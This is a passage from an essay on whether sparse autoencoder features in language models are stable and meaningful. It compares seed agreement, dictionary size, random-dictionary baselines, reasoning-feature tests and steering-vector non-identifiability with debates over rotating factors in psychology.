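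They then built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run, but each direction they found in the plane had about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. The runs found the same plane but usually different axes in it, much as psychologists studying mood ratings agreed on the plane but not on its axes.

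The simulation shows that this can happen, but the evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. A shared subspace with more than 450 dimensions is a much looser constraint than a shared plane. It might also just contain the directions in which GPT-2's activations vary most, which any SAE would have to cover.

A newer result goes against the simplest version of the rotation account. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that, on Pythia-70m, units with many close neighbours reappeared across runs more often than isolated ones. They had expected crowded units to be unstable, because a crowded region would leave the SAE free to rotate its directions. The matches seem to be real, since matched units were active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90. Crowded regions may be where the model has many distinct features that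 every SAE needs.

Their SAEs also became much less stable as they became less sparse. With 64 active units, 64 per cent of features reappeared in both of the other runs. With 128 the figure was 56 per cent, and with 256 it was 3 per cent. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 dimensions, so 256 is the largest number of active units for which the spark condition could hold. Many units in those last SAEs hardly ever fired, but even among the others, only about 16 per cent were stable.

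### How finely to divide

Factor analysts argue about how many factors to keep, and Rohe and Zeng's journal factors split when they extracted more. SAEs have the same problem on a larger scale, because nothing in the activations limits the size of the dictionary. In an early example, one unit responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger SAE instead had three base64 units, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

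Leask and colleagues studied this with eight SAEs on GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 units. They took units from a larger SAE and added them to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the unit had contributed something new. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented the same information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Both cases were common. The SAE with 1,536 units had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the SAE with 768, so smaller SAEs leave out some features. Other units in larger SAEs resembled several units in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

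They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, much as Thurstone had factor-analysed his own factors. It used 2,304 new units to rebuild 49,152 directions, with about four active for each. A unit for Albert Einstein decomposed into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given the labels of a unit's parts, a language model picked the original unit from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

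This is good evidence that the Einstein unit can be divided, but it doesn't show that "German" and "scientist" are indivisible, or that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining them. The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so these decompositions leave out much of what distinguishes one unit from another. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is the right one and advise researchers to try several and choose the one that suits the task.

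### Artificial activations with known features

Thurstone knew the dimensions of his boxes, so he could check his factors against them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on SAEs. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about twenty of them. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 units and the correct average sparsity, information that researchers don't have for a real model.

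| Type of SAE | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active units to a whole batch of activations rather than to each activation, and Matryoshka SAEs learn a hierarchy of features. When some features were rarer than others, as they probably are in language, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them missed more than 90 per cent of the features. Explained variance, a common measure of quality, therefore did not show this failure.

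The uneven frequencies explain much of this. The SAEs mostly found the most common features, and because of the way the data were generated, the most common 8 per cent produce more than half of the variance. The rarest features appear only about three times in a million activations, so any method might miss them. The failures with equally common features are harder to explain. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, yet the other three explained about 67 per cent of the variance with directions that were almost all wrong.

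### Random dictionaries on real activations

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones, as Thomson had compared Spearman's tables with dice. They used three kinds. In one, the directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder learned. In another, the directions could move, but only to a cosine of 0.8 from their random start. In the last, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so the SAE could learn only its directions and its thresholds for activity. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 units on Gemma 2 2B:

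| | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept with one unit | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Labels written by a language model predicted the activity of the fully trained units with 90 per cent accuracy, and the activity of the units near their random starting values with 88 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so the usual tests can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

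That conclusion is fair for some tests, but "match" is too strong for the baselines as a group, because no single baseline in the table comes close to the trained SAE on every row. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The strongest baseline is also only partly random, because its directions can move until their cosine with their starting directions is 0.8. A direction that moves this far can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. Among 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.09. These SAEs could therefore learn a good deal about the model's features. Even when only the directions are random, the encoder still learns when each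 unit should fire, and the labels and the concept test depend only on that. The random encoder is therefore the better control for those two tests. It did worse, with only about 30 per cent of its units having labels that were more than 70 per cent accurate.

Still, it detected concepts with 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 72 per cent for full training. Among tens of thousands of units, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

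Agreement between seeds may be a more useful check than labels. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their study on a GPT-2 with random weights. Labels for its SAE units could still score highly, but the share of stable units fell sharply. In the trained model, they compared removing stable units with removing four times as many unstable ones, since unstable units fire less often. Removing the stable units damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

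### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a list of what the model truly uses. A unit that fires on insults can help a moderator even if another SAE would split it in two. Stable features can also sometimes give a good reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, built new SAEs from the most stable ones, and recovered nearly all of the explained variance after brief further training.

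Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative only if it carries over to others. Classifiers built on SAE units have failed when the kind of text changed, and a researcher can't predict when that will happen without knowing which features the data could determine. This objection is serious for someone trying to guarantee that a model is safe, but it matters much less for someone exploring a model for ideas to test by other means.

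The better defence is that researchers can experiment on a network. They can change one unit's strength in the middle of a computation and see what the model does, or rewrite the input and see whether the unit still fires. Psychologists have no equivalent experiment, because they cannot raise a student's verbal factor by one standard deviation and leave everything else as it was.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested units that seemed to represent reasoning by changing the input, and found none that passed all their tests. They picked units that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few words that strongly activated each unit, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45 and 90 per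 cent of the candidates. For the rest, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated the unit, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

The L1 penalty is one reason SAEs might favour such cues. When the directions are at right angles, the penalty reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. Suppose λ is 0.4, the word "wait" contributes a strength of 1 in one direction, and the reasoning contributes 0.1 in each of a hundred others. Both parts of the activation have length 1, but the SAE keeps 0.8 of the cue and none of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues selected their candidates by comparing two kinds of text that also differ in style, so other units might track reasoning better. But their tests refuted labels that high activity on reasoning text had seemed to support. A table of correlations between mental tests could never refute the labels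 given to Thurstone's factors.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three kinds of claim, each needing stronger evidence than the one before: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that a particular output would have been different if a particular activation had been different. A good reconstruction and an accurate label support only the first kind. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half can be read as stronger than the evidence supports, though this depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

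An intervention can show that changing something inside a model changes its output, but Joshi and colleagues argue that it may identify only a way to control the model, not a variable that the model itself uses. The causal editing test in Korznikov and colleagues' table is an example. It replaces the strengths of some units for "Paris" with their strengths for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The test first learns which units to exchange, and with 73,728 to choose from, it can produce a useful change by combining directions that mean little individually. Even the SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.55. Success shows that the chosen units together carry the information about countries, but it puts almost no constraint on the direction of any single unit.

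Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a similar argument about single directions. For small changes, the effect of adding a vector v to an activation is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond. If v₀ is a direction to which the outputs do not respond, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and no test of the model's behaviour can say which is the real direction for honesty or politeness. On models from Meta and Alibaba, they added random directions at right angles to vectors for five traits, and the trait scores changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average.

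They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. In one case the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, yet produced similar sentiment scores. They take this as striking evidence that many directions are equivalent, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. The algebra is more convincing than this comparison, and it also applies to SAE directions.

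It also has a consequence for rotation. Take two directions u and v at right angles, and turn them by 45 degrees. The effect of the first new direction is

J(u + v)/√2 = (Ju + Jv)/√2

As long as the changes are small, a researcher who has measured the effects of u and v can therefore calculate the effect of every other direction in their plane, so experiments on one pair of axes cannot contradict an account that uses another pair. The researcher's choice to measure countries and languages can make u and v look better than the turned axes, because u changes only the country and v only the language, while each turned axis changes both. The choice of words determined the axes for mood in the same way.

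Larger changes can provide evidence that depends less on what the researcher measures, because a network's response to them is not proportional to their size. Suppose a neuron in a later layer switches on when the activation goes far enough along u, regardless of its position along v. The network's own computation then distinguishes u from the other directions in the plane. On the rotated axes, the switching point along one axis would depend on the position along the other. But a later layer has thousands of neurons, and if they respond to many different directions, no single pair of axes will be simplest for all of them.
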